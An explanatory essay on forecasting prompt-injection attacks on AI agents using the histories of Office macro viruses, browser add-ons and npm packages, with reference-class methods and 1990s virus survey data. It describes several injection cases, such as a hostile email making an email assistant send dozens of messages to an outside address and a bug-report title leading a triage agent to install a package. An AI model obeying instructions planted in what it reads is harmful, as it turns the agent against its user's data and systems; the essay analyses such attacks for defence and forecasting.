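# Forecasting attacks on AI agents from the histories of macro viruses, browser extensions and npm packages

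## How documents, add-ons and AI agents come to run a stranger's instructions

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, such as by reading their mail, browsing the web or running code. It takes in a lot of text written by other people, some of whom write it to turn the agent against its user. These attacks date only from the early 2020s, so forecasters have a short record to work from. Macros in Microsoft Office documents, plug-ins and extensions in web browsers, and the packages that programmers download from a library called npm are older technologies that let an outsider's code run on someone's computer with that person's own permissions. Each has a longer, dated history of attacks and of the defences that vendors eventually built. Forecasters can use those histories to make starting estimates of how fast successful attacks on agents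 will grow and when protections will become standard.

A stranger's program is dangerous because of the permissions it gets. An ordinary desktop operating system gives a program the rights of whoever started it, largely regardless of who wrote it. If a user can open, copy or delete a file, so can any program the user starts. The technologies differ mainly in how a stranger's program gets started.

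### The older technologies

A macro is a small program stored inside a document and run by the application that opens it. Microsoft describes it as a series of commands for automating a repeated task. Legitimate macros do routine work, such as reformatting monthly sales figures, and users can view and edit the document without them. A user can start a macro by hand, but Word also runs macros with certain names automatically. According to Microsoft's *Auto Macros*, one of these names makes a macro run each time the user opens an existing document, and others take effect when Word starts or a document closes. Whoever wrote a document could therefore choose commands that would run on the reader's machine when the document opened. The Concept virus of 1995 spread this way.

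Later versions of Office disabled macros and showed a warning bar with an Enable Content button, so the stranger's program ran only after the user clicked it. Current versions on Windows no longer show that button for files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes a new banner that offers only a link to further reading. To run the macro anyway, the user has to open the file's Properties window and tick a box marked Unblock. Macros from a publisher or folder already marked as trusted on the user's machine run as before.

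A plug-in is separate software, such as Flash or an ActiveX control, that a browser loads to run a web page's active content, such as animations, video and games. Once the user has installed the plug-in, active content can start as soon as a page loads, and anyone with a website may have written it. Google's *NPAPI Plugins*, a 2009 guide for Chrome extension developers, warned that code in a plug-in has "the full permissions of the current user" and that Chrome did nothing to confine it. (NPAPI was the interface that connected plug-ins to Chrome and several other browsers.) A hostile page usually still needed a flaw in the plug-in to use those permissions, and the guide advised developers to keep their plug-ins away from web pages where possible. Macro writers needed no such flaw, because the macro language could already reach the user's files.

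A browser extension is an add-on, such as a password manager or ad blocker, that can read or change what the user sees in the browser. It usually comes from a store. The user approves the extension when installing it, and the browser may show a prompt such as "Read and change your data on google.com". The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says that an extension that reads passwords on a site it has permission for is working as intended. If an update asks for new permissions, the browser disables the extension until the user agrees. An update that stays within the old permissions doesn't need the user's agreement, so a user who approved one version has in effect approved whatever the author, or a later owner of the author's account, releases under those permissions. Heule (2015) called extensions "the most dangerous code to user privacy" in the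 browsers of the time, partly because users had stopped paying attention to the warnings.

A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a package registry is a public library from which developers' machines install packages automatically. The npm registry serves JavaScript programmers. When a developer types one command, npm fetches the package, everything it depends on, everything those packages depend on, and so on. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) found that the average npm package in 2018 named 2.8 others directly, but the full chain brought in about 80. The developer was implicitly trusting some 40 maintainers, most of them presumably strangers.

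Some packages carry an install script, a program that runs during installation, before the developer has used anything in the package. npm's official documentation page, *scripts*, says package authors should almost never write one, since the only valid use is compiling code for the particular machine. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that these scripts ran with the developer's own operating-system permissions. Attackers adopted them for their speed. GitHub, which runs npm, explains that an install script can steal credentials immediately, whereas code inside the package runs only when a program calls it.

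That changed in July 2026, when GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12 no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the developer has allowed them. A month earlier, GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had described the procedure, in which the developer reviews the pending scripts, approves or denies each package, and keeps the resulting list with the project. This stops a hostile package from running install scripts without approval, but the package can still act later, when the developer's program calls it. JavaScript doesn't isolate packages from one another, so the package then has all the powers of the program.

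### Agents and prompt injection

Definitions of "agent" have varied. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's definition, which Willison found much vaguer, is a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user. Both definitions are useful here because tools let an agent do damage, and acting on the user's behalf gives it the user's permissions.

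An AI agent is roughly a model that uses tools in a loop. The model receives a request, such as to summarise the morning's mail, and names a tool, such as one that fetches the inbox. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then processes all the text so far and either picks another tool or writes its answer. Each turn can add text from outside, and what the model does next depends on all of it.

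The text a developer gives a model can combine trusted instructions with untrusted data. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a trusted prompt asks for a job applicant's strengths and weaknesses and is followed by the untrusted text of the applicant's CV. The model receives both as one continuous sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that nothing inside the model separates data from instructions. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV that says to approve the application, the model may act on it as though the recruiter had typed it.

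Developers wrap outside text in labels and train models to give priority to the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary, and an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggests why. They found that models identify the speaker more by a passage's style than by its label. Their attacks imitated the way a model writes its own reasoning. They then reworded the same content to remove the resemblance, a change that a human reader would barely have noticed. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, as Willison reported in June 2026 in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*.

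Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022 for attacks that exploit this weakness. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides them by the attacker's relation to the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else, who has placed instructions in a page, message or file that the agent reads and follows. Direct injection has no close parallel in the older histories, since it resembles a person writing a macro for their own spreadsheet. It threatens others when the assistant has powers that the user should not have. In mid-2026, attackers got into well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot for access, although Willison doubted that anything so simple counted as prompt injection.

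Indirect prompt injection is the form that resembles a macro virus. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it and tested it on products of the time. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and the researchers found that text on the page, even text the user could not see, could steer the chatbot. They concluded that processing retrieved text is much like executing arbitrary code when a model has access to outside sources. The attack also scales easily, because one poisoned page can affect every user whose agent reads it.

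What an attacker gains depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Willison recorded a case in January 2026 in which a user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarise recent mail. A single hostile message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an outside address. Superhuman has since fixed the fault.

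### Reading and installing

In all these cases, content arrives from outside, software on the user's side executes it, and it acts with the user's permissions. Security engineers call this software a confused deputy, because someone without its authority can steer it. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a blog post by someone who works on browser security at Microsoft, applies the term to agents and traces the problem to computers that keep code and data in the same memory. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes a similar weakness in the American telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could command the switch by whistling into the handset. The phone system fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s. Language models do not yet have a separate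 channel for control signals.

A stranger's instructions reach the user's machine by either a reading route or an installing route. The reading route requires the user only to open or read something, without deciding to trust its author. Macro documents, web pages with active content and injected text all arrive this way. The installing route requires the user to add something they expect to run, which can be an extension, a package, a skill or a tool server. Skills and tool servers are newer and are made for agents. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. A tool server is a program that offers agents tools or data through a shared interface, usually the Model Context Protocol, which Understanding Data describes as an open standard that lets any compatible agent use the same server.

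| Technology | Everyday example | What executes the content | What it can reach | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | A supplier's invoice arrives as a Word file | Word | The user's files and programs | Reading |
| Plug-in | A news page carries an animated advertisement | Flash, inside the browser | Anything the user can, if the advertisement exploits a flaw | Reading |
| Extension | A shopper adds a coupon finder | The browser | Pages on every site the shopper approved | Installing |
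| Package | A developer adds a library for formatting dates | npm, then the developer's own program | The developer's files, network and credentials | Installing |
| Agent reading a message | An assistant summarises the inbox, including mail from a stranger | The model and its tools | The rest of the mailbox and any connected tool | Reading |
| Agent with a skill | A user adds a skill for filing expenses | The model and its tools | Whatever the agent can reach | Installing |

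The division matters for forecasting because attacks and defences happen at different points on each route. On the reading route, an attacker has to get a document, page or message in front of each victim, and the company that makes the application can block the route by changing a default setting. On the installing route, a store or registry can inspect what it distributes, but an attacker who takes over one trusted author's account can reach all of that author's users.

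Some attacks involve both installing and reading. Users installed Flash, but the hostile content came with the web page, so attacks through Flash count as reading. Likewise, an attack on an agent through an email tool server counts as reading if a legitimate server delivers a hostile message, and as installing if the server itself is malicious.

A single agent can also carry an attack from one route to the other. The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an agent to sort bug reports on its public project page. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that a report's title could lead this agent to install a package, whose install script would then run. He also showed that an intruder could then steal the credentials used to publish Cline's software on npm. Cline's developers were slow to act on the warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of the product. According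 to Willison's March 2026 account, that version did nothing worse than install another agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who downloaded it.

In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy them into a new document it was drafting, which could then spread them in the same way. This was a researcher's demonstration, not an attack in the wild. The method closely resembles that of Concept, a macro virus that spread through Word documents 31 years earlier, but it doesn't need a macro.

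### The two questions

The first thing to forecast is the rate of successful attacks on agents. Attempts are a worse guide to this than they were for macros, because a macro that is allowed to start executes the same commands every time, whereas a model may follow an injected instruction once and ignore it the next time. When Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it, about 6,000 attempts produced no leak. Virus researchers distinguish an encounter, in which an attack reaches a machine, from an infection, in which the attack succeeds. A forecast for agents has to make the same distinction and compare the number of successes with the number of agents and tasks that attackers could have reached.

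The second is when protections become standard, meaning that most products ship with them switched on or a platform requires them of everyone. The mere existence of a protection matters much less, because people may have to turn it on themselves. Organisations could already set a policy to block macros in files from the internet before Microsoft made the block a default. Agents now have both optional and default protections. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests through which an injected instruction could leak data, but OpenAI's head of security has said that it is not meant for everyone. Anthropic went further in August with the automatic check that reviews actions in its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. It made the check the default for new sessions on most plans, though this covers only one company's product.

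## Choosing what to forecast and which past technologies to compare

A good forecasting question names an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for judging the outcome, so that anyone can check the forecast afterwards. For example, a forecaster could estimate the probability that, by 31 December 2027, one campaign of indirect prompt injection will succeed against at least 10,000 user accounts, according to the affected vendor, a national cybersecurity agency or a court. "Will AI agents be exploited?" is a poor question because attackers have already exploited some agents, and two people could look at the same evidence and still disagree about the answer.

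### Milestones and their tests

The source used to decide whether a forecast came true should be chosen with some care. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, notes that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. News stories are a weak substitute. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives the example of a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

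Research papers can also mislead. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and a later paper called this attack, EchoLeak, a "real-world" exploit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classed it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. The registry holds 487 public records of agent-related events and marks harm as realised only when a real party suffered a consequence. By that test, harm occurred in 92 of the 110 attacks and attempts in the wild, 2 of the 199 records from responsible disclosure (mostly flaws that researchers had reported to vendors), and 3 of the 86 research demonstrations. The remaining 92 records are accidents with no attacker. A forecaster who counted all 487 records as successful attacks would overstate the number more than fivefold.

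The same gap existed for early PC viruses. Around 1990, Kephart and White tracked incidents for IBM in a large, stable population of business PCs (*How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*). Only 15–20% of the viruses in their collection had ever appeared in an incident there.

A fixed list of dated events, or milestones, makes it possible to compare the histories of different technologies. Each milestone needs a test that an outsider could use to decide whether it has been reached.

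| Milestone | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: public demonstration | A researcher publishes a working attack on a product in general use | A demonstration virus for Word, 1994 |
| Attack: first case in the wild | The attack succeeds against someone who had not agreed to a test, and the victim, the vendor or an investigator confirms it | The Concept virus, 1995 |
| Attack: first mass outbreak or large loss | One campaign succeeds against 10,000 machines or accounts, or costs its victims $1 million | The Melissa virus, 1999 |
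| Attack: routine criminal use | Police or security firms report profit-seeking attacks by unrelated groups in four consecutive quarters | Emailed documents whose macros install banking malware, 2010s |
| Defence: warning | The product alerts the user before a stranger's content acts, and the user can carry on regardless | Word 97's macro dialog |
| Defence: optional control | A user or administrator can switch the protection on | Office policies that block macros from the internet |
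| Defence: on by default | A new installation has the protection without anyone choosing it | Microsoft's default block on those macros, 2022 |
| Defence: removal of the feature | The current version cannot run the content, and no setting restores it | Flash in web browsers |

The thresholds of 10,000 and $1 million are arbitrary. A forecaster should fix them before looking at the data, since it is easy to pick a threshold afterwards that lets a favourite case qualify. The choice of unit also matters. CERT (1999), an American centre that coordinated responses to computer attacks, reported that one site received 32,000 copies of messages containing Melissa within 45 minutes. That figure counts encounters with the virus and is a poor guide to how many machines it infected.

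On the defensive side, it can be hard to tell a warning from a default protection. Word 97 showed its macro dialog by default, with "Disable Macros" preselected. The dialog counts as a warning because one click let the macros run and, according to Virus Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999), users could turn it off permanently. The second forecast is about defensive norms, meaning standard protections, and a default in one company's product is not enough to establish one.

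### What to divide by

A count of attacks also needs a denominator. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, imagines a town of 1,000 people with 100 violent crimes a year and a city of 100,000 people with 1,000. The city has ten times as many crimes, but each resident faces a tenth of the risk. Jardine then compared counts with rates in more than 30 series of cybercrime figures from 2008 to 2014, dividing by measures such as internet users, websites and data traffic. In every case, the counts looked worse than the rates. In some series, including newly found browser vulnerabilities, the count rose while the rate fell.

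Use of agents is growing quickly, so the same thing could easily happen with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful attacks rise from 20 in one year to 60 in the next, while the number of tasks agents carry out rises from 10 million to 100 million. The attack rate would fall from 2 per million tasks to 0.6, even though the number of attacks tripled.

The choice of denominator depends on the technology:

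- Incidents per 1,000 machines suits macros, because each PC that opens documents is a potential victim.
- Malicious items per store listing suits extensions, packages and skills. It describes the state of the store, but it gives a hostile extension with three users the same weight as one with three million, so a forecaster also needs the number of installations.
- Injected pages per million pages crawled tells a forecaster how much hostile text is waiting for agents that browse. It measures potential encounters only, and depends heavily on which pages the crawler visits.
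- Successful attacks per million agent tasks comes closest to the risk that a user runs. Vendors are usually the only ones who know how many tasks their agents perform, and a task that involves reading 200 web pages gives attackers many more chances than one that involves reading a single email.

Public registries can't fill the gap. Kumar and colleagues warn that their records don't show how many systems were deployed, and that each campaign gets one record however many victims it had. The number of records also depends on who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 75 came from a single security research website.

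A correct figure can mislead if readers apply it to the wrong denominator. In 1991 the market research firm Dataquest surveyed North American organisations and reported what share had encountered at least one virus. The *New York Times* misreported this as 63% of 600,000 PC users having encountered one. Kephart and White thought such reports made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

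Kephart and White corrected for organisation size with a simple method that can be reused. If each PC has a small, independent chance *r* of letting a virus into the organisation during a year, then an organisation with *N* PCs has at least one incident with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Dataquest found that 26% of organisations met a virus in 1990. From this figure and the sizes of the organisations surveyed, Kephart and White calculated a rate of 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs. At that rate, an organisation with 100 PCs had about a 4% chance of an incident in the year, and one with 10,000 PCs had a 98.5% chance. A survey finding that most companies have suffered an attack on an agent may therefore reflect little more than the companies' size.

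Rates can also mislead. The security researcher Dan Geer, replying to Jardine in a 2015 column for USENIX, a computing association, accepted that counts mislead but argued that online losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few rare events can do most of the damage. The rate of incidents can therefore fall while the worst incident gets larger. IBM's figures show a mild form of this concentration of damage. When the company was first rolling out its antivirus measures, only 12% of incidents involved more than five PCs, but these accounted for 59% of infected machines. Forecasts for agents should state the size of the largest expected event alongside the rate.

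### Reference classes and structured analogies

Once a forecaster has chosen a question and a unit, they can look for past cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting in three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past cases, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case within that distribution. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its cases are comparable to the new one.

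The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work underlies the method, used to illustrate it with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The first estimates came from what Kahneman called the inside view, which is based on the details of the project. The expert's recollection supplied the outside view, which ignores those details and is based on how similar projects turned out.

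An inside-view forecast for agents would be based on how models process text and which defences are in development, while an outside-view forecast would be based on how long other technologies took to get from one milestone to the next. Flyvbjerg acknowledges two limits of the outside view that matter here: a good reference class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology, and past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. There is also some doubt about which class to use, since an agent resembles a macro in some respects and a package in others. Kahneman advised comparing more than one class, according to Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). The forecast is probably about right if the classes agree and needs more thought if they don't.

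Three or four histories are too few for a proper distribution. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes a related method for small numbers of cases. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible, notes how each one resembles and differs from the target, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and matches the analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. The administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

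Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from anyone who recognised one. Participants chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict, so guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

| Method | Correct forecasts | Number of forecasts |
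|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| Expert offered one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Expert offered two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Part of the benefit came from the fixed rule. Experts who had just listed and rated their analogies were right 42% of the time when they made their own predictions, compared with 46% for the rule. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies, and a quarter of those predictions were correct. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped.

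Experts who thought of several analogies were more accurate, but this may be because they knew more. Pooling every analogy, instead of using each expert's closest one, lowered accuracy to about 40%, so a longer list is not useful in itself.

This evidence is modest because it covers only eight conflicts, experts were not randomly assigned to methods, and unaided judgement beat the analogies on the nurses' dispute by 73% to 57%. Green and Armstrong also asked which decisions people would make, but not when they would make them. Their results therefore give some support to using analogies to predict which kind of defence vendors will adopt for agents, but no direct support to using them to predict when vendors will adopt it or how fast attacks will grow.

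The method also depends on who picks the analogies. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm movement. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but called the execution "disturbingly flawed" in his 2013 blog post *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*.

### Scoring the three histories

We want to forecast what form the standard protection for AI agents will eventually take. Agents need two sets of scores because hostile content can reach them either when they read it or when it is installed. Browser plug-ins and extensions share a history but differ enough to need separate rows. The scores are illustrative, and a second rater could reasonably change any of them by two points.

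| Past technology | Similarity to an agent reading outside text | Similarity to an agent with an installed skill | Protection that vendors adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | 8 | 4 | Default block on content from the internet |
| Browser plug-ins | 6 | 3 | Removal of the feature |
| Browser extensions | 3 | 7 | Store review and permission prompts |
| npm packages | 3 | 8 | Install scripts off unless the developer approves them |

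Macros score highest as a comparison for reading because macro attacks, unlike most plug-in attacks, did not depend on a flaw that a vendor could patch. For skills, npm packages score slightly higher than extensions because both skills and packages can reach well beyond web pages.

Under the highest-score rule, the forecast for agents that read is a default block on instructions from outside, and the forecast for skills is an approval step before their scripts run. Under the second-highest-scoring analogy for reading, the forecast would instead be removal. Kahneman said this kind of disagreement called for more thought, and here it exposes a difficulty with both analogies. Most people could do without Flash or without macros in files from strangers, but an agent that could not take in outside text would be of little use.

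### The quiet cases

Macros, browser add-ons and npm come to mind as analogies because their attacks became famous. Choosing cases this way introduces selection bias, since a forecast based only on technologies that suffered major attacks will predict major attacks for anything compared with them. Forecasters can correct for this by also looking for technologies that were open to the same kind of attack but had little trouble.

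Muttik's *Macro Viruses* (1999) reports that someone had long ago proved that a self-copying macro could be written for the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3, but that such viruses never became a problem. The macro language was simple and could reach files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen an infection happen on their screens. A guide from the 1990s, also titled *Macro Viruses*, rated both Lotus 1-2-3 and WordPerfect, a word processor with its own macros, as minimal risks, with no known macro viruses in the wild.

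Another word processor, Ami Pro, got a virus called Green Stripe in January 1996, but the same guide records no cases in the wild. One reason, according to F-Secure's *Green Stripe*, is that Ami Pro kept macros in a separate file, which people were likely to leave behind when they passed on a document.

HyperCard, an Apple program released in 1987, let people build and share "stacks" of on-screen cards containing small scripts. Its viruses did spread among real users. HyperActive Software, a company that catalogued them, describes one called MerryXmas as the only prevalent HyperCard virus for many years. Most of the others were nuisances. One typed the word "Pickle" into the user's text and could crash the machine, and another removed MerryXmas wherever it found it. TidBITS's *New Virus Targets HyperCard Stacks* (1995) said that Mac owners who didn't use HyperCard had nothing to worry about.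 The catalogue mentions some deleted stacks and lost work, but no theft or large loss.

Adding these four cases to the four famous ones (macros in Microsoft Office, plug-ins, extensions and npm packages) changes the base rates. A raw fraction such as 4 out of 4 would imply certainty, which so few cases can't justify. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the probability as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* of *n* past cases had the outcome.

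| Question | Famous cases only | With the quiet cases |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers use it in the wild? | 4 of 4, or 83% | 5 of 8, or 60% |
| Does it suffer a mass outbreak or large loss? | 4 of 4, or 83% | 4 of 8, or 50% |
| If attackers use it in the wild, does a mass outbreak or large loss follow? | 4 of 4, or 83% | 4 of 5, or 71% |

These percentages depend on which technologies are included in the class. Muttik also mentions experimental viruses for the drawing program CorelDRAW and the database Access. Counting those two as quiet cases would lower the 50% to 42%. HyperCard's classification is also uncertain, because HyperActive Software gives no figure for the number of Macs that MerryXmas infected. If the virus infected more than 10,000, the 71% would become 86%.

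The last row of the table applies to agents because they have already been attacked in the wild. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues list 44 such attacks that did real harm, though these used several methods besides indirect prompt injection. Lotus 1-2-3, WordPerfect and Ami Pro were never attacked in the wild, so they drop out of the calculation, and the quiet cases lower the estimate much less than they would have in 2022.

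The quiet cases should stay in the comparison even if their protections do not carry over to AI agents. Injected text can be invisible to the user, unlike an infection in Lotus 1-2-3, and it travels inside the page or message, unlike an Ami Pro macro. These differences are good reasons to lean towards the higher estimates, but not to ignore the quiet cases. Muttik explained why Lotus 1-2-3 had stayed quiet in 1999, after Word had shown what a macro virus could do. According to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, a chapter from a book on malicious code, antivirus researchers had known since the 1980s that such viruses were possible, and the industry was perplexed when they did not take off in Lotus 1-2-3 or WordPerfect.

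## Macro viruses from 1995 to the default block of 2022

Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger were among the researchers who discussed macro viruses in the 1980s, and Harold Highland published a paper on them in 1989, according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*. The first macro virus for Microsoft Office, a demonstration called DMV, came out in December 1994. *Document Macro Viruses* explains that DMV's author left the code readable so that users could examine it.

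Concept followed in July 1995 and spread among people who had not agreed to any test. It copied itself into the template that Word loads when it starts, and from there into the user's other documents. Virus Bulletin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (1996) describes how badly this upset the expectation that viruses would die out once people stopped using DOS, the older PC operating system. People expected this because there were about 10,000 viruses for DOS at the time, but fewer than 20 for Windows and three for Windows 95. Concept needed only Word, so it could spread on any operating system that Word ran on.

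People also send each other documents far more often than programs. The National Computer Security Association (NCSA, 1997) surveyed 300 large North American sites and asked how their most recent virus had got in. Respondents blamed an email attachment in 36% of macro virus cases, compared with 2% for boot viruses, an older kind that hides in the start-up area of a disk. The sites counted 11,481 machines infected with Concept in the first half of 1996, 13,662 in the second half, and 10,750 in just the first two months of 1997. By then macro viruses of all kinds made up 80% of reported infections.

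The number of different macro viruses grew quickly too. *Big Macro Attack* (Roll, 1997) reported that Virus Bulletin listed 530 of them in April 1997, less than two years after Concept. This count is a poor measure of attackers' effort because many of the new viruses were accidents. Word 6.0 sometimes damaged macros while copying them, and the damaged copies could often still spread. Muttik counted about 200 variants of the Npad virus, all but the original produced this way, and considered such damage the main source of new macro viruses in 1997 and 1998.

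Melissa appeared on 26 March 1999. When someone opened an infected document, the virus used Microsoft Outlook to email copies to the first 50 entries in their address book, so the next victims got a message from someone they knew. Within days CERT estimated that Melissa had affected at least 100,000 workplace computers, and the FBI later put the cost of the clean-up at $80 million.

*Special case* (1999), an excerpt from that year's NCSA survey, reports a measured infection rate for Melissa. Organisations interviewed after the virus's release had 482,869 PCs, of which 3,650 were infected, or 7.6 per 1,000. All the infected PCs were in 20 organisations with a total of 48,225 PCs, so the rate within those organisations was 76 per 1,000. The excerpt multiplies both rates by four to get monthly rates of about 30 and 300 per 1,000. This extrapolation is unreliable because most organisations contained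 the virus within several days. Recovery took no longer and cost no more than for other virus outbreaks of the time, although 20 cases would reveal only a large difference.

### The infection surveys

NCSA, later renamed ICSA, repeated its survey every year, and the results are the best available record of how often viruses infected office PCs. For the 1997 edition, interviewers telephoned 300 sites drawn at random from a list of those with at least 500 PCs, excluding schools and universities. The sites had 728,798 PCs in total. Interviewers asked for the person most responsible for dealing with viruses and needed an average of six calls to complete an interview.

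The table combines several reports of the surveys. ESJ's *Viruses Breed Macro-Level Headaches for Companies* covers 1996 to 1998, Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* extends the figures to 2000, and Datamation (2004) and TechNewsWorld's *Viruses on the Rise Despite Antivirus Software* cover the last two years. The final column uses separate tallies from Zenkin's *The Number of the Beasts* (2000) and from the antivirus company Central Command, whose October 2004 list appeared in SecurityInfoWatch's *Top 12 Viruses for October 2004 Named by Central Comand* (2004).

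| Year | Infections per 1,000 PCs a month | Encounters per 1,000 PCs a month | Most reported virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10 | – | Concept (macro) |
| 1997 | 21 | – | Cap (macro) |
| 1998 | 32 | – | Cap (macro) |
| 1999 | 80 (88 in some accounts) | – | Class (macro) |
| 2000 | 91 | – | Ska (worm), January to May |
| 2003 | 108 | 201 | – |
| 2004 | 116 | 392 | Netsky.P (worm), October |

The surveys did not measure the same thing throughout, which affects any growth curve fitted to these figures. In 1997 NCSA asked how many "virus encounters" a site had had, meaning any discovery of a virus on a PC, diskette or file, and then called the answers infections. By 2003 ICSA was reporting encounters and infections separately, and an encounter could be as minor as a blocked email attachment. The early figures probably include some viruses that people caught before they infected anything, so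 true infections may have grown more than the table suggests. The figures up to 2000 also cover only January and February, whereas Datamation's for 2003 come from a full year's total of 2.7 million encounters.

NCSA's 1997 summary put the rate at 33 to 35 encounters per 1,000 machines, while the later series put it at 21 using the same interviews. The sites reported 20,388 encounters for February, or 28 per 1,000 PCs. The summary instead multiplied an average of 85 encounters per site by 300 sites and included servers among the machines, which gives 34. But 20,388 encounters average 85 per site only if there are 240 sites. The most likely explanation is that about 60 sites gave no number. NCSA would then have assumed that these sites resembled the others, while the calculation that gives 28 counts them as having had no viruses. The later series uses that calculation and averages January (14.9)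 with February (28.0) to get 21, which is therefore probably too low.

The survey also relied on respondents' memory. The reported infection rate for February was about twice the rate for January in both 1996 and 1997. Infections can't have been doubling every month, because the rate for January 1997 (14.9) was barely above the rate for February 1996 (14.4). Respondents probably remembered the most recent month best, and fewer may have been able to give a number for the month before. NCSA acknowledged that respondents' estimates could be wrong by as much as 50% in some cases. The sponsors included the antivirus vendors Symantec, McAfee and Trend Micro, which had an interest in high numbers, though the data show no sign that they altered any.

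Press reports also introduced errors. Several, including the Sydney Morning Herald's *Virus attacks up 50% in 2004* (2005), reported that the 2004 encounter rate rose by about 50%, but an increase from 201 to 392 is 95%. Someone may have divided the increase by the new figure instead of the old one, which gives 49%. Datamation reported that infections grew by 12% a year from 1996 to 2000, but a rise from 10 to 91 over four years is about 74% a year. Stanford University's page attributes the 1999 jump partly to Melissa, which came out in late March and so can't have affected the January and February figures. Happy99, an email worm that Zenkin lists as Ska, is a more likely cause.

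Zenkin's tallies are a rough check on the surveys. They come from the incident reports that Virus Bulletin published each month, and dividing the leading virus's count by its share gives a total for the year. There were about 4,800 incidents in 1996, 4,700 in 1997, 5,700 in 1998 and 25,200 in 1999. The last figure leaves out 8,622 reports of ColdApe, a virus that sent a message to a researcher every day from each infected machine, because Virus Bulletin had at first counted every message as a new incident. The number of reports did not grow in 1997, when the ICSA rate doubled, but it more than quadrupled in 1999, when the ICSA rate rose two and a half times. The reports have no denominator, so they can't be used to determine which source is right. In both sources, 1999 was much worse than any earlier year.

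The last two surveys are the most useful for separating attempts from successes. Encounters nearly doubled between 2003 and 2004, but infections rose by only 7%. Infections per 100 encounters fell from 54 to 30, so a forecast of infections based on the growth in encounters would have been much too high.

### The decline and return of macros

By 2004 the surveys were mostly measuring worms, which are programs that send themselves from machine to machine. Email worms spread faster than macro viruses, which relied on people to pass on infected documents. Zenkin found that macro viruses were already losing ground to worms in the first five months of 2000. LoveLetter, a script that arrived as an email attachment, caused nearly 80% of the incidents in ICSA's 2000 survey, after adjusting for the size of each outbreak. All 12 viruses on Central Command's list for October 2004 were worms.

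Macro viruses may have declined because virus writers found something faster, or because Office had become stricter about running macros. Both changes happened around the same time, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

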